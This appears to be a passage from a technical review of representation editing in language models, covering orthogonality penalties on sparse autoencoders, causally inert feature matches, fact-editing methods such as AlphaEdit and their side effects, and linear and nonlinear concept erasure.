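The strongest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but the two weaker ones gave worse results. If orthogonality alone determined how much an edit disturbed the model, we would expect results to improve steadily as the penalty increased.

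The benefit also varied with the concept. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals instead of names, the new animal appeared in 93.4% of solutions with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without one. For locations, the figures were 56.4% and 60.0%, so there was no gain. The researchers suggest that solutions often don't mention the location. A smaller experiment with names in Llama 3.2 1B gave results similar to those in Gemma.

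The penalty did not clearly make features less interpretable. Given a description of an SAE feature, another language model picked the matching text out of five between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and there was no significant difference between penalties. But the SAE with the strongest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the one without a penalty. Miller and colleagues do not report reconstruction error, so it is unknown whether the penalty made reconstruction less accurate. Among the SAEs of Costa and Tolooshams, the ones with the most clearly orthogonal co-active features reconstructed activations least accurately.

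This experiment does not use blocks that the model already had. The penalty applies equally to all pairs of features, whether or not they occur together, and both the SAE and the model had to adapt to it. The penalty can remove unusually large overlaps, but it can't make the dictionary noticeably more orthogonal than a random one, because Welch's bound requires a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.0205, compared with 0.0208 for random directions.

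Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that was active on words such as "aquarium". The model solved the problem correctly and called the man "Aquaman". The edit's effect on the output depended on how later layers combined the new feature with the rest of the sentence.

### Features that an SAE matches but does not detect

An SAE can contain the correct direction for a feature and still fail to show when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a toy autoencoder with eight hidden dimensions and 32 features, each on for 5% of inputs. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the ten least important.

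Bal trained SAEs with 128 directions on the hidden activations and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some SAE direction was at least 0.90. He then presented each feature alone and checked whether the matching SAE direction activated. If it never did, he called the match causally inert, since deleting an inactive direction from the SAE's code can't change the output.

He compared a well-trained SAE, which used four directions per input, with a degraded one that used 13. The well-trained SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matches were inert. The degraded one recovered 18, with three inert matches. All five inert matches involved features in opposite pairs. The two features in such a pair share an axis, so the same SAE direction matches both almost perfectly, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. The SAE's encoder allows only positive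 strengths, so the direction becomes active for one feature and stays off for the other, which makes the second match inert.

For example, one SAE direction was useless for detecting feature 8 but worked well for adding it. The direction matched feature 1 with a positive sign and feature 8 with a negative sign (cosine −0.9997 for feature 8). It was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. But when Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8 appeared in the output, and the effect on feature 8 was 310 times the average effect on the other features.

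A list of SAE directions with positive strengths hides the fact that two features point in opposite directions along the same axis. An auditor who treats the axis as one block avoids this problem, because the sign of the coordinate distinguishes the two features. Opposite pairs are therefore a practical reason to read subspaces instead of separate directions, even though the two features may have nothing in common.

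The SAE may have represented the missing features in another way, though. If nothing in the well-trained SAE represented the two features with inert matches, they would add about 2 × 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.033 to its squared error. Bal reports a reconstruction loss of about 0.011 for SAEs with this setting. If that figure, like the training loss, sums the errors over all dimensions, other directions must have represented much of the signal. The matching procedure considers only the closest direction and ignores its sign, so it could miss a slightly less accurate match that activates.

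The paper's claim that up to 77% of recovered features are inert needs qualification. The figure comes from an earlier run of the degraded SAE, in which 17 of 22 best matches were inert. The detailed results identify only one of those 17 as passing the 0.90 threshold. Bal attributes the high rate mainly to competition between SAE directions, only 13 of which can be active at once. Opposite pairs explain the five inert matches in the later run, which used one toy network and one random seed.

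Bal also used 83 concepts to test a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of these was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the result does not show that the inert concept belonged to an opposite pair.

### Editing facts outside a protected subspace

Methods for editing facts in language models already use orthogonality to limit side effects. One of them, AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025), changes the output matrix W of an MLP. When the model processes a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", the MLP's hidden neurons produce a vector k, called the key, and W maps it to a value v = Wk that carries information about the subject.

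To change the value by r, a simple method adds the matrix rkᵀ/|k|² to W. This also changes the value for any other subject whose key overlaps with k. If the other key has the same length and a cosine of 0.1 with k, its value changes by a tenth of r. AlphaEdit reduces this leakage by collecting keys for facts that should stay the same and finding the directions that those keys do not use. Let P be the projection onto these unused directions. For a single fact, and without the terms that keep the update small, the change is then

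Δ = r(Pk)ᵀ / |Pk|²

A protected key k′ has Pk′ = 0, so Δk′ = 0 and the MLP's output for that key stays exactly the same.

The size of Δ is |r|/|Pk|, so if only a tenth of the key's length lies in the unused directions, this guarantee requires a change to the weights ten times larger than without the projection. Keys outside the protected sample can still overlap with Pk, and the larger update then affects them more.

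The larger difficulty is that there may be no unused directions. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the keys of a real model usually cover every dimension, at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions along which the keys vary very little as unused. The protected keys still have small components along these directions, so each edit changes their values a little, and the changes add up. On Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that this leakage grew over 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an earlier method without the projection.

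Their own method restores a penalty on changes to the preserved facts, also protects earlier edits, and recalculates the projection after a fixed number of edits, such as 1,000. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits. The protected subspace therefore has to change as edits accumulate, unlike a permanent block in the model.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, measured side effects after 2,000 edits. One benchmark, CounterFact, asks the same kind of question about closely related subjects. The other, ZsRE, asks questions outside the scope of the edit. In the table, a higher score means that more of the other answers were correct or kept their original preference:

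| Model | Related subjects, before and after | Out-of-scope questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 → 69.0 | 31.9 → 32.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 78.1 → 66.1 | 25.0 → 26.0 |
| GPT-J | 83.4 → 75.7 | 27.5 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0 → 80.0 | 37.2 → 46.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.1 → 55.2 | 12.4 → 0.5 |

In the first four models, the edits damaged answers about related subjects but not answers to out-of-scope questions. This resembles the damage between siblings in a block and may have a similar cause, since related subjects probably have similar keys. The comparison is inexact because the two benchmarks use different edits and scoring, and the low starting scores on ZsRE leave less room for damage.

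The protection can also fail as the number of edits grows. In Llama 3 8B, the success rate of edits on CounterFact fell from 99% after 2,000 edits to 49% after 5,000, and the score on related subjects fell to 49.5. General abilities and the model's handling of unsafe requests also deteriorated after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, which Suresh and Hariharan could not explain. They also found incoherent generated text after only 2,000 edits, but could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the code caused it.

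Gemma 2 2B had problems with both benchmarks, and only 45% of the CounterFact edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan tentatively blame a normalisation step that Gemma applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit assumes that a change in W adds linearly to the residual stream, but the normalisation rescales that change. If they are right, a later non-linear step can make edits designed with linear algebra fail in practice. They did not test this explanation by altering the normalisation.

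However, some edits should spread to related facts. If someone edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes three traditional tests of an edit: whether it works on its own prompt, whether it carries over to paraphrases, and whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Newer benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits also test whether the edit changes the model's answers about facts that follow from it. An orthogonal block might help keep unrelated answers the same, but later layers have to produce the consequences by combining the edited variable with others.

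### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to remove all information about a variable, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, the most widely used linear method, in 2023. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes it as removing all linearly encoded information about a concept while distorting the rest of the representation as little as possible. For a concept with two values, LEACE needs to remove only one dimension. It finds that dimension from labelled examples, so the model doesn't need to have a natural block for the concept.

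*LIBERTy* also points out that erasing a concept requires a value that means the concept is absent. A patient may have no cough, but a text that names a nurse or a surgeon has no neutral occupation to substitute. The same problem arises for blocks whose variable has a value on every input, such as the previous token. One can replace that value or remove the differences between values, but no value means the variable is absent.

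LEACE often has small effects on other abilities. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used it to remove syntactic features from translation models. A linear classifier could still translate individual words from the edited representation almost as well as before. In most cases, a classifier trained to recover the erased syntax got every word right in 0% of sentences. This is a lenient test of removal, since a classifier that gets 60% of words right would get every word right in only 0.6% of ten-word sentences.

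*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment, one dimension at a time, from BERT, an older language model, and compared this with removing random directions of matched strength. The LEACE edits passed 8 of 11 checks of whether they specifically affected the intended concept. This suggests that erasing a single direction can have a selective effect, but not reliably.

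Removing only linear information can leave most of a concept in place. Suppose a coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability for one class and always 0 for another. Both classes average 0, so a linear method finds no difference, but the absolute value of the coordinate separates them perfectly.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) measures how large this remainder can be. On text embeddings with 300 dimensions, a classifier predicted the concept with 88.0% accuracy before erasure and 84.5% after LEACE, where chance is 50%. Methods that target non-linear information removed more of the concept, but also more dimensions:

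| Method | Dimensions left | Accuracy on the erased concept | Accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| LEACE | 299 | 84.5% | 75.7% |
| FaRM | 264 | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 168 | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD | 75 | 75.8% | 73.8% |

LEACE barely affects the main task partly because it removes so little. LEOPARD's results also suggest that the concept does not occupy a small orthogonal block, since a classifier could still predict it fairly well from the remaining 75 dimensions. Yet removing 225 dimensions lowered accuracy on the main task by only two points. A single task score is therefore a poor measure of side effects, because it can miss damage to anything the task does not use.

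PCA is less precise than LEACE for erasure. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) studied embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, which the first principal component separated into clear clusters by language. Removing language with LEACE made the clusters overlap. Removing principal components instead improved results on the paper's own tasks less consistently and strongly reduced performance on a general embedding benchmark. A principal component can follow one variable closely and still carry information about others, so a component that shows a clear pattern may still be unsafe to delete.

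These editing and erasure methods all build a subspace for a particular purpose, using labelled examples, a sample of facts or a training penalty. No one has tested whether blocks that a model forms on its own would work better. One could find blocks with a method such as NDM, erase the same concept in three ways (within a block, with LEACE, and in a random subspace of the same size), and compare how much each damages a wide range of other abilities. Measuring the damage to other values of the same variable separately from the damage to unrelated variables would show whether the model's own blocks give the protection that the geometry predicts.
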